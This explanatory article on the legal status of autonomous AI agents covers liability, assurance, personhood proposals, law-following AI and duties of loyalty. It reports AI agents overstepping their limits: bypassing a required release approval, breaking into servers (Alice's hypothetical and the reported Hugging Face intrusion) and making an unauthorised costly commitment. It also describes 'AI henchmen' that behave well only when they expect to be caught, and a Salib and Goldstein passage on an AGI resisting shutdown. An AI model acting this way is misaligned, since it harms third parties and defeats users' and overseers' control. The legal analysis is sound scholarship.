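# Autonomous AI agents in law: legal status, liability and engineering assurance

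## What an AI agent is, and how law and engineering hold its makers to account

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, with limited human supervision. Companies use AI agents to write and run software, serve customers and manage schedules. Individuals use them as personal assistants, often with access to their email, files and payment cards. No legal system treats an AI agent as a person, so nobody can sue or punish one. When an AI agent causes harm, courts use liability law to decide which person or company must answer for it. The people who build and run these systems have to show in advance that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers call this assurance.

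Large companies account for most of the recent growth in use. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. A November 2026 survey by Genpact, a company that sells AI services, found much higher use. According to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 79% of respondents reported AI agents in production, though only 20% described their use as broad and consistent. A firm with a single agent answering invoice queries can truthfully report having agents in production, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how much work has passed to agents.

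### Three features that matter for liability

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent, as Raji and Bashir found in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed articles on the subject. For liability, it is more useful to ask which features of a system make blame hard to assign. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), identifies autonomy, planning and action through tools. It records the views of a working group that IMDA convened from government, universities, law firms and industry, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

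Autonomy is the degree to which the system runs without human intervention between instruction and outcome. A person may approve every step or see only the result. Planning is the ability to break a goal into smaller tasks, choose between approaches and try another when one fails. A tool is software that the AI agent can use to perform actions such as searching the web, updating a database or making a payment. The range of tools largely determines how much damage a malfunction can do.

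The Singapore group discussed an incident that involved tools, replanning and autonomy. An AI agent had fixed a bug in a company's software and was ready to release the fix. The rules required the head of engineering to authorise the release, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval requirement and released the fix. Without tools, it could only have proposed the change. Without the ability to replan, it would have stopped at the missing approval. With less autonomy, somebody would have seen the workaround before it took effect.

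These features come in degrees, so *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy. Users bear most of the liability at the lowest level, and it shifts towards developers at higher levels. The brief takes British law on self-driving vehicles as its model and argues that responsibility should depend on who has control.

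There is also some disagreement about whether physical machines count as AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts drones, vehicles and robots if they select and take actions without a human approving each one. Raji and Bashir left such devices out of their review on the ground that their governance differs from that of software. For liability, the wider definition is better. With both a delivery robot and a purchasing program, a court has to decide who answers for a choice that no human made, even if engineers tested the two in quite different ways.

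### Chatbots, and two meanings of "agent"

A chatbot produces text, and a person has to act on it before much happens. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. No worker lost money until an owner followed that advice. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) illustrates the difference between a chatbot and an AI agent with two everyday requests. Someone who asks for a draft email reads it and decides whether to send it. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to a conference may find that the agent has compared airlines, entered the card details and bought the ticket. One user woke to find that his AI agent had committed him to a sponsorship at Davos costing about $31,000.

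A chatbot's user can review its answer before acting on it, so the user's own judgement, however poor, is the last safeguard. An AI agent removes that review, so any safeguard has to be in place before the task starts, in the system's design and permissions, or has to interrupt the task while it runs.

The word "agent" can also cause confusion, because lawyers used it long before programmers did. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) takes its definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law. Both parties must agree to the relationship, and the legal agent must act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent also owes the principal loyalty.

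Agency law fits software badly. A program is not a person, does not consent to anything, and cannot be disciplined in the usual ways. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who authorises up to $100 for an overnight delivery. A human legal agent who spends $150 without authority owes the extra $50, but an AI agent has no money to repay it. Calling a program an agent therefore does not make it a legal agent, although courts may still borrow ideas from agency law when they decide what its user authorised.

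### The chain of actors

Several organisations are normally involved in bringing an AI agent into use. IMDA's working document lists nine kinds of actor, some quite specialised, but six are enough to follow most disputes. "Developer" covers both the maker of the underlying model and the builder of the finished system.

| Actor | Within its control | Largely outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and method, safety tests, built-in guardrails, stated limits on use | How others adapt, instruct and use the model |
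| Tool provider | The tool's code, security, access rules and rate limits | When an AI agent calls the tool, and for what purpose |
| System builder | Choice of model and tools, standing instructions, approval and monitoring features | The deployer's use of the system and the quality of its data |
| Deployer | The job assigned, permissions to read, change or delete data, oversight procedures | Design flaws in the system, failures of outside tools |
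| User | The goal, the context and limits in the instructions, approvals at set points | Design flaws in the system, failures of outside tools |
| Third party | Very little beyond challenging a decision or seeking a remedy | Every decision along the chain |

One company often fills several of these roles. A model developer that sells a finished assistant to the public is also the system builder, and a bank that builds AI agents for its own staff is both builder and deployer.

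Responsibility is hard to divide between model developers and deployers. A developer can change how the model behaves but has little idea what a deployer, such as a dental practice, will use it for. The practice knows what it wants done but cannot alter the model. Some members of the Singapore group concluded that developers should guard against general risks, such as false output or leaked data, and leave the risks of each use to deployers. Others said that developers should do more, including telling everyone else about the base model's weaknesses, because they have the most control over it. The group accepted that the division would depend on the facts of each case.

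The chain grows even longer when AI agents delegate to each other. In an interview with Farrar, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person giving a task to one AI agent, which splits the work among thousands of others. No human can then easily reconstruct who or what decided each step.

### The legal vocabulary

IMDA's paper contains a hypothetical case to which most of the basic legal terms apply. Alice uses an AI personal assistant from Company Y and instructs it to ask her before doing anything sensitive. She then tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document on the servers of a cloud provider, Z, which is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into Z's servers to get them. In its written reasoning, it describes this as a high-impact step on which it would normally consult Alice, but notes that she is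 asleep and the class might fill up. Z loses money from the disruption. The break-in also exposes the documents of other people, some of whom become victims of identity theft.

Alice, Company Y and Z are all *legal persons*, meaning human beings or entities, such as companies, that can hold rights and duties in their own name. The AI agent is not one, so anyone who wants compensation must claim it from a legal person.

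Alice and Company Y have a *contract*, an agreement that the courts will enforce. Its terms make Alice responsible for what the assistant does and include a warning that it may act unexpectedly. Contracts let businesses divide risks efficiently in advance, but the stronger party can use them to push most of the risk onto the weaker one. They also bind only the parties who made them, so the identity-theft victims cannot enforce any promise in Company Y's terms.

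Those victims would have to rely on *tort*, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The most common tort is *negligence*. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, fell below the *standard of care* that the law expects of a reasonable person in that position, and thereby caused the loss. The loss must also be of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The claimant normally has to prove all this, which is hard when three or four companies hold the evidence. In some relationships, typically employment, *vicarious liability* makes one person liable for another's wrong.

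Under *strict liability*, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent, but must still connect the harm to something the defendant is legally responsible for, such as a dangerous activity or a *defect* in a product. Courts decide whether a product is defective by considering the safety people may expect, or by comparing it with a safer design that was feasible.

The two aims of liability rules that matter most here are compensation and deterrence. Compensation restores the injured party, as far as money can, to their position before the harm. Deterrence gives people a reason to avoid causing harm. The same rule may serve one aim well and the other badly. A claim against the richest company in the chain may compensate Z in full, but it will prevent nothing if that company could not have stopped the break-in. Much of the debate about AI agents is therefore about who controlled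 what.

### Assurance and certification

Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system has a required property, such as safety. If Company Y had wanted such confidence before selling its assistant, its engineers would first have written down the setting: a general-purpose assistant, open to the public, with a web browser and access to personal data. They would have listed the ways it could do harm, including acting without permission when the user could not be reached. They could then have run many trials in which the AI agent needed permission and nobody answered, counted how often it went ahead, added restrictions and run the trials again.

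Engineers can use established methods to inspect and test the parts of such a system that are ordinary code, such as a rule that blocks payments above a limit. The language model that does the planning is harder to check, because it may respond differently to the same request and its makers cannot predict its behaviour by reading its code. The evidence about it is therefore mostly statistical and holds only for conditions similar to those tested. No number of trials would show that the assistant will never break into a server, so somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and for whom. An assurance case sets out the argument and evidence for that judgement in a form that other people can examine.

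Certification is a formal statement by an authorised or independent body that a system or process meets set requirements. For example, aviation authorities certify the design of a new airliner before airlines may carry passengers in it. How informative a certificate is depends on those requirements. If Company Y were certified for how it manages software projects, a buyer would learn something about the company's practices but little about what the assistant does when a server is down.

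### Control before harm and control after it

Engineers and regulators mostly use engineering assurance to judge whether a risk is acceptable before harm occurs, while courts mostly apply liability law afterwards to decide who must pay. Blycha and colleagues complain that courts decide slowly and retrospectively, through processes unconnected to the digital systems in which the conduct took place. This is a fair description of litigation, but it leaves out deterrence, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

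The administration of US President Donald Trump is relying on existing liability law as a deterrent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, summarises a Bloomberg report in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks prefer this approach to new rules. It deters companies only if they believe they would lose in court, and the legal experts Bloomberg consulted had doubts. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own, and it is unclear whether the builder or the business using the system should be liable. California's AB 316, as Yao explains, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a complete defence. The law does not settle how to divide responsibility among the companies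 involved.

Regulation uses both kinds of control. Another Californian law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to maintain safety frameworks, a control in advance, and to report critical incidents afterwards. Both kinds depend on the same records. An *interaction log*, the time-stamped record of an AI agent's instructions, tool calls, approvals and actions, lets engineers notice when a system is drifting from its task. Yao proposes that courts use it as the main evidence of where the agent departed from what its user authorised.

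The two overlap in a case that California brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had gained access to the internet during a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. A court will therefore examine, after the harm, the precautions OpenAI took before it. Testing is one of the main ways of producing assurance, but here the harm arose during a test, so assurance work done before release does not necessarily come before harm.

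The Singapore group accepted that every actor in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care and the break-in might still have happened. A negligence claim would then fail, and Z and the people whose data leaked would bear the loss. Stanciuc describes two proposals in the US Congress that would treat that outcome differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so a developer that had set such limits could still avoid liability. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

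## Whether an AI system can be a legal person

Some lawyers and researchers want to make certain AI systems legal persons, so that victims like those in Alice's case could claim compensation from the system even if no human or company had been careless. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) has little doubt that most legal systems could do this, but whether they should is a harder question.

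### A bundle of separate capacities

Legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that varies from one kind of person to another, as Solum (1992) explains in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. The capacities that matter most for AI systems are owning property, making contracts, suing, being sued and being punished. Legal systems can grant these separately. American companies have all five but lack the human defendant's right against self-incrimination. Ecuador's constitution gives rights but no duties to the country's ecosystem, and lets anyone in Ecuador sue on its behalf. In 2011 private citizens used this power to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed.

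Some of these capacities are of little use without others. Chesterman points out that a claimant who wins damages against an AI system gets nothing unless the system can own money. The system will have money only if somebody provides it or lets the system earn it. Proposals to make AI systems liable for harm therefore tend to become proposals to let them own property and trade.

Lawyers disagree about why companies are legal persons. Some regard a company as an efficient way for a group of people to deal collectively with outsiders. Others think it is a real entity that exists before the law recognises it. Chesterman finds that courts and legislatures mostly act on the simpler view that a company is a person because the law makes it one, for some purpose such as encouraging enterprise. That reasoning could extend to an AI system. The view of a company as a group acting collectively fits an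 AI system poorly, because humans make the system but are not its members.

Ships are the other common precedent. A ship can do great damage far from home while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore allows a claim against the ship itself, as Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owner does not appear and satisfy the claim, sell it to pay the claimant. Some lawyers see this as only a way to reach an absent owner. Either way, arrest works because a ship is valuable, is in one place at a time and usually has an owner who wants it back.

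### Arguments for AI personhood

Solum approached the question by considering whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. The law allows only legal persons to be trustees. He imagined a program that begins by helping a human trustee with simple trusts. The program becomes a better investor than the trustee, so people who set up trusts start requiring the trustee to follow its advice. Eventually someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, because a human would charge a fee and might embezzle the money.

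Solum then considered two objections. The first was that a program has no assets, so it could not compensate the trust for careless investing, as a trustee must. He replied that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. A program also cannot be jailed, but he thought this mattered little for deterrence if the program was incapable of stealing. The second objection was that a program would lack judgement. If told to buy Imperial Russian bonds, it might keep buying them after the revolution because their prices were low.

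AI agents now cope with unexpected events far better than the programs of 1992, so the objection that they lack judgement is weaker. But the lack of any way to punish a program is a more serious problem than Solum assumed. He conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent system might commit a crime on its own initiative, and OpenAI's AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face.

The European Parliament (2017) gave the idea its greatest political prominence. In its resolution on *Civil law rules on robotics*, passed by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways to deal with harm caused by robots. One was to eventually give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The others included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register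 linking each robot to its fund. Parliament also said that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human.

Hundreds of AI experts objected in an open letter that AI personhood would be ethically and legally inappropriate. A draft parliamentary report on intellectual property from April 2020 opposed giving AI personality of any kind. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) reports that the idea has not resurfaced in later resolutions.

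Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, make a narrower proposal. They describe an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and does harm years later. Borrowing from maritime law, a court could treat the agent as the defendant, seize its funds and "arrest" its software. The researchers would ask which rights and duties are useful for each system, and see no point in looking for an essential quality, such as consciousness, that makes something a person. An AI agent might therefore face sanctions without getting a vote. It would also need a stable identity, through registration or cryptography, so that claimants could find it.

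That last condition is hard to meet. Software can exist in many copies, and a court that seizes one may leave the others running. An AI agent without an owner also has nobody to pay for its release, so the claimant gets only what is left in its account. The proposal may still be useful for the occasional ownerless system, but it is a weak reason to give legal personhood to an AI agent that a company owns and runs, since the claimant can sue the company.

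### Contract rights as a route to peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) are concerned more with preventing a war between humans and AI than with compensation. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They expect such systems to be misaligned by default, meaning that they would pursue goals humans do not want. Under present law an AGI would be its developer's property, and a developer who noticed the misalignment would want to switch it off or reprogram it. The AGI would have reason to resist. The two sides would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do best by attacking first, whatever the other did, although both would be better off at peace.

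Threatening the AGI with legal penalties would add little deterrence, because it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down would not work well either, because humans would lose something each time they honoured it, so the AGI would expect them to withdraw it.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. They illustrate the effect with an ordinary sale. Each cell of the table lists the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second.

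| | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the goods |
|---|---|---|
| No enforceable contract: buyer pays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| No enforceable contract: buyer refuses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Enforceable contract: buyer pays | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Enforceable contract: buyer refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, the buyer does better by refusing to pay, whether the seller delivers (5 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). The seller has the same incentive not to deliver, so both refuse and each gets 1. If a court will make a party who breaches pay damages, breaching yields only 2, so both perform and each gets 3.

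A contract between humans and an AGI not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the victim of a breach would not survive to sue. But the two sides could make billions of small bargains, such as exchanging computing power for a cancer treatment. As the expected gains from trade grew, each side would have more to lose by attacking.

Even then, each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so the outcome depends on trust as well as payoffs. Salib and Goldstein also accept that an almost omnipotent AI would have nothing to fear from humans and nothing to buy from them. Because property rights could help an AI system gain power, they would grant those rights on the condition that it not use its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny it broad privacy rights and the right to copy itself.

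The argument is coherent, but it relies on payoffs chosen for the model and assumes that AI systems rationally pursue stable goals. It has little bearing on the claims courts face now. An AI agent that processes a company's invoices is not bargaining for its survival, and a supplier it pays wrongly or not at all can sue the company.

### Liability shields and empty pockets

The main objection to AI personhood is that it could let companies avoid liability for losses their AI systems cause. A trading firm could, for example, register its riskiest program as an electronic person, give it $10,000 and take the profits as a service fee. If the program then caused a $5 million loss, the firm would say that the program was responsible. Chesterman argues that the gaps in existing liability are often overstated, and that personhood would give companies and individuals an incentive to shift risk onto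 their machines.

Limited companies already shift risk in this way, and legislators accept it because it encourages investment. As safeguards, a company's name has to show outsiders that its liability is limited, and a court can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the people behind the company liable for what it did. But courts rarely do this, and it only works if somebody is directing the entity, which may no longer be true of an AI agent that has run by itself for years.

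New kinds of legal person have left creditors without a legal remedy before. The International Tin Council, through which a group of states traded in tin, ran up large debts and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors could not sue it in the English courts, and the House of Lords found no rule that would make the member states pay. The judges had no precedent for an entity of this kind. Any legislature that created electronic persons would have to settle in advance who could sue them, who would represent them in court and who would pay if they could not.

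Punishing an AI system would also be difficult. A fine deters a company because human managers want to protect its money and their own. According to Chesterman, a fine would influence an AI system only if the system were programmed to maximise financial gain without regard to the criminal law. Authorities can already remove a dangerous system from use by recalling the product or revoking a licence, and developers can correct its behaviour without a conviction.

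AI Frontiers' commentary *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) replies that an advanced AI agent would have goals and need money or computing power to achieve them, so a court that could take those resources away might influence its conduct. This is possible in principle, but the commentary acknowledges that the overall effect is unclear. For a penalty to work, the agent would have to know about it, care about the resources at stake and remain in use long enough for the loss to matter. A developer that can retrain or replace the agent within months is a more promising target for deterrence.

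### Whether capital or insurance fills the pocket

If an AI system has no money of its own to compensate claimants, a legislature could require someone to deposit, for example, $1 million in its name before registering it as a person. The deposit would cover a modest first claim, but a $3 million loss would leave two-thirds of the damage unpaid, and earlier claims might leave nothing for later claimants. The law could require someone to replenish the deposit, but that would have to be a human or a company.

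Compulsory insurance is better, because an insurer can pay successive claims from premiums collected across many systems. The European Parliament suggested adding a fund for cases where no insurance cover exists. But in practice a developer, deployer or owner would have to buy the policy before the system starts work. Car insurance works in this way without making cars legal persons. Chesterman similarly argues that if a central fund pays the damages, the AI system's personality is "a mere formality".

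Insurance also leaves gaps. Solum noted that it may not cover intentional wrongdoing. If a court regarded the break-in by Alice's assistant as intentional, the insurer might refuse to pay the people whose data leaked, unless the law forbade that exclusion. Another option on Parliament's list would have capped the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund or jointly bought insurance. A company whose liability is capped has less reason to prevent the worst accidents, although premiums that reflect its precautions could restore some of that incentive. Insurance can answer much of the empty-pocket objection, but a claimant whom the insurer pays has little need to sue the AI system.

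### A company under software control

Software may already be able to obtain most of the benefits of personhood without a new law. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) proposed doing this through a limited liability company (LLC), an American business form. An LLC's owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. They can arrange its management largely as they like in a contract called an operating agreement.

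A program that is not a legal person could still control one through a limited liability company (LLC). A human founds the LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the program's decisions, and then withdraws. If the company survives without members, it is still a legal person and can own property and make contracts as the program decides.

Chesterman calls this a "somewhat tortured" reading of the law. On a different reading of New York's LLC law, and of a uniform act written for states to adopt, a company cannot be left without members in this way, though software might still gain effective control of one. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern rejects the prediction that courts would block the scheme because it is unfamiliar or because they fear robots. A shorter piece by Bayern (2019) describes a version that keeps thousands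 of members but lets them act only unanimously, so in practice none of them has any power. This version is stronger because it does not depend on whether an LLC can exist without members. Bayern adds that one permissive state may be enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, other states generally accept the rules of a company's home state on how it is organised.

LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's method works. He connects it with online businesses that run independently of their owners, take payment in online currencies and hire people for work in the physical world. With such a company, the empty-pocket problem would arise under existing law. Creditors could collect the company's debts only from its own assets, and a court that pierced the corporate veil might find no one to hold liable. Claimants could still sue the founder or developer for that person's own negligence,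 if they could identify the person and prove the negligence.

### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. AI Frontiers counted bills to do so in 12 states since 2022, and four of those bills had become law by September 2026.

| State | Status | Main provisions on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (HB 720) | Law since 2022 | No personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects or environmental entities |
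| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | No personhood |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | No government body may recognise AI as a person |
| Tennessee | Law by September 2026 | No personhood |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; not law by September | No personhood |
| Ohio (HB 469) | Not law by September 2026 | No personhood, marriage, property or corporate office; AI declared not conscious |
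| Missouri (HB 1746) | Not law by September 2026 | As in Ohio, with rules on who is liable |
| Wisconsin (AB 959) | Not law by September 2026 | No marriage or other legal rights; AI declared not conscious |

Bills were also pending in South Carolina and Washington in mid-2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. In some states, AI was only a minor part of the legislation. Washington's bill, which followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, would deny legal status to AI, the weather and astronomical objects. Its sponsor described it as a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda".

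The sponsors of the more recent bills have given both practical and religious reasons. Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's bill, told Straight Arrow News that he wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto their AI (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). In Ohio, Thaddeus Claggett cited the doctrine that only humans bear God's image. His bill would declare that no AI system has "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

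Maynard's concern is reasonable, but a ban on personhood does not determine which company must pay. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' official summary of *HB 1746*, the bill would also make the owner or user who directed an AI system responsible for harm, and the developer liable for defects. If a company had deliberately left a subsidiary short of money to avoid paying damages, a court could pierce the corporate veil and hold the parent company liable, which directly addresses the liability shield.

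The Missouri bill would also void any appointment of an AI system as a company's director or manager, which seems aimed at arrangements like Bayern's. An operating agreement that only requires an LLC to follow a program's output might fall outside the bill, because it doesn't appoint the program to a position. AI Frontiers notes that the exclusion laws do not settle whether AI agents can run a corporation.

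Critics mainly object that the bans are premature. AI systems have no legal rights now, so the bans have little immediate effect and mostly prevent judges from recognising AI personhood later. The Regulatory Review criticises the laws for having no expiry dates or provision for scientific review. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade, and proposes that such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in mid-2026.

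The Regulatory Review also says that these laws close the question permanently, which is an exaggeration, since a later legislature can repeal them. The criticism is stronger against the clauses on consciousness, because a legislature can keep companies liable for what an AI system does without deciding whether the system has experiences. The broadest bans may also hinder more limited reforms, such as giving AI agents legal duties without any rights.

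## Giving an AI system legal duties without making it a person

The law could also impose duties on an AI agent without granting it rights. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops this position at length and calls such an entity a legal actor, as distinct from a legal person, which also has rights. To create a legal actor, the law must treat some actions as the entity's own and impose duties that those actions can breach.

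Some entities, such as Ecuador's ecosystem, have rights without duties, but the reverse is much rarer. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They concede that it may be hard to withhold rights indefinitely once AI agents become important to the economy. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a more ordinary precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

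The argument for imposing legal duties on an AI agent is that it can read a law and change its plans accordingly. We don't blame an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it were able to do so and could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder. In practice, a legislature would have to impose that requirement on the knife's maker, and every version of the proposal to give AI agents duties faces the same difficulty.

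Language models can work from the ordinary text of the law, whereas earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code. In a 2023 test that the article cites, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82% of the time, though models recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time. Today's models are far more capable, so making an AI agent obey the law is now a harder problem than getting it to interpret the law.

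### AI henchmen and the duty to refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues describe an "AI henchman" as an AI agent that is loyal to the person it works for and treats the law only as a source of possible penalties. It would avoid crimes that were likely to be detected and commit those that seemed worth the risk. It would not testify against its user in exchange for a lighter sentence, and its memory might be erasable. It might even hide a crime from its user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. Many people who would never hire a criminal might still buy an AI agent that breaks the law in small ways for them.

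A law-following AI agent would refuse illegal instructions and avoid using illegal methods on its own initiative. The idea comes from agency law, under which a human agent has to obey only lawful instructions and remains personally liable for an unlawful act even if the principal ordered it. Alice's assistant broke into Z's servers without being told to. A law-following assistant would not have done so, even if Alice then missed her class.

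The case for giving AI systems legal duties is strongest in government. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a prison and forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could have sued a human warden, and the state would probably have covered the damages. The prisoner cannot sue the AI warden because it is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state in the example is immune. Human soldiers and officials can also refuse to take part in a coup, and a government staffed by AI agents that follow illegal orders would lack that safeguard against dictatorship.

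The article proposes barring AI agents from such posts unless somebody has demonstrated that they follow the law. That might protect another prisoner's eyesight, but imposing a legal duty on an AI warden that has no money would not compensate the prisoner already harmed. To provide compensation, a legislature would have to waive the state's immunity or make an official or agency liable for the warden's actions.

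Many offences require a mental state, such as knowing that a statement is false. Courts could infer an AI agent's knowledge or intent from the information it received, its instructions and its written reasoning. The law could instead drop the mental element and forbid AI agents to make false statements to obtain property. That rule would be easier to test, because engineers can count false statements without deciding what the system knew. But it would also cover innocent mistakes, so it seems better suited to being a design requirement than a basis for punishment.

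### Training, testing and enforcing obedience

Developers could train AI agents to follow the law by extending methods they already use. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of principles, and the 2023 version favoured responses least associated with illegal activity. OpenAI's February 2025 specification required its models to comply with applicable laws. Both companies have since rewritten these documents. An agent trained this way could look up the current law as it worked and consult a human lawyer in hard cases.

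O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify before use that an AI agent will obey the law even when instructed not to. Testers could give it illegal orders, and lawful tasks that are easier to complete by breaking the law, and count how often it broke the law. They would also have to count the lawful requests it refused, because a high refusal rate is not enough. In OpenAI's own tests in early 2025, GPT-4.5 refused between 85% and 99% of prohibited requests but complied with only 71% to 85% of permitted ones. Those tests were about the content it would produce, and later models may do better. A more serious problem is that an AI henchman, by definition, behaves lawfully whenever it predicts that it will be caught, so good conduct in a test that it can identify as a test proves little.

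O'Keefe and colleagues combine several enforcement measures. Fines and tort claims could deter people from developing, possessing, deploying or using AI henchmen. In high-stakes settings, people would have to show that an AI agent follows the law before deploying it. The law might also deny legal effect to some of an AI henchman's actions, and operators of large computing systems could refuse to run one.

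All these sanctions fall on people and companies. One reason to place a duty on the AI agent as well is that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. If the law imposes no duties on an AI agent, there is no wrong to attribute to the company that deployed it. But a legislature can fill this gap without imposing duties on the agent. A Rhode Island bill of 2025 would make developers of certain models liable for some injuries if the model's conduct would have been negligent, or an intentional wrong, had an adult human done the same.

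### Operational agency: the system as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would give AI systems neither rights nor duties. They treat a system's observable features as evidence of fault in the people behind it. In their main example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can say that the request was innocent, and the developer can say that the product has many lawful uses.

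Mukherjee and Chang use three features as proxies for concepts that the law normally applies to humans. A court might apply them to CreatorBot as follows.

| Feature of the system | Stands in for | What a court could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The objective that the developer and user gave it, and whether copying protected material served that objective |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | Whether its plans anticipated that the material would be protected |
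| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Filters, approval steps and limits on creating further AI agents |

The court would then place these findings in a causal graph, a diagram that links each human choice and each AI agent's action to the harm. It would use the graph to divide responsibility among the developer, any company that later retrained the model, the deployer and the user. Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to five cases, including a collision involving a self-driving vehicle and price-fixing by algorithms.

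Safety architecture is probably the most useful evidence of the three features, because a person or company chose it. If CreatorBot could create unlimited copies of itself without approval, somebody decided to allow that. The other two features are less direct evidence. CreatorBot might predict an infringement that nobody at the company foresaw, and that prediction would show little about the company's own foresight unless similar predictions had appeared in testing. The method can reveal fault that a system's autonomy would otherwise hide, but it cannot provide a defendant when everyone involved took reasonable care.

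### Loyalty to the user

An AI agent can obey every law and still work against its user. Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and $450, but pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human legal agent who did this would breach the fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires agents to put the interests of the person they act for first.

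The scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain earlier proposed a similar duty for online platforms (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). They wanted companies that hold personal data to owe their customers obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. Congress never adopted the idea, but Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would apply a version of it to AI agents used by consumers.

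Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee.

The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would create a right of delegation for users of online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. A user could appoint a "custodial user agent", software that the user has expressly authorised to deal with the platform within documented limits, and could withdraw that authority at any time. The software could shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as the user. An Amazon customer could therefore use her own AI agent. Goodman writes that if she chose Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served her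 interests and not the company's.

The draft addresses its duties to the software itself. A custodial user agent must:

- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising;
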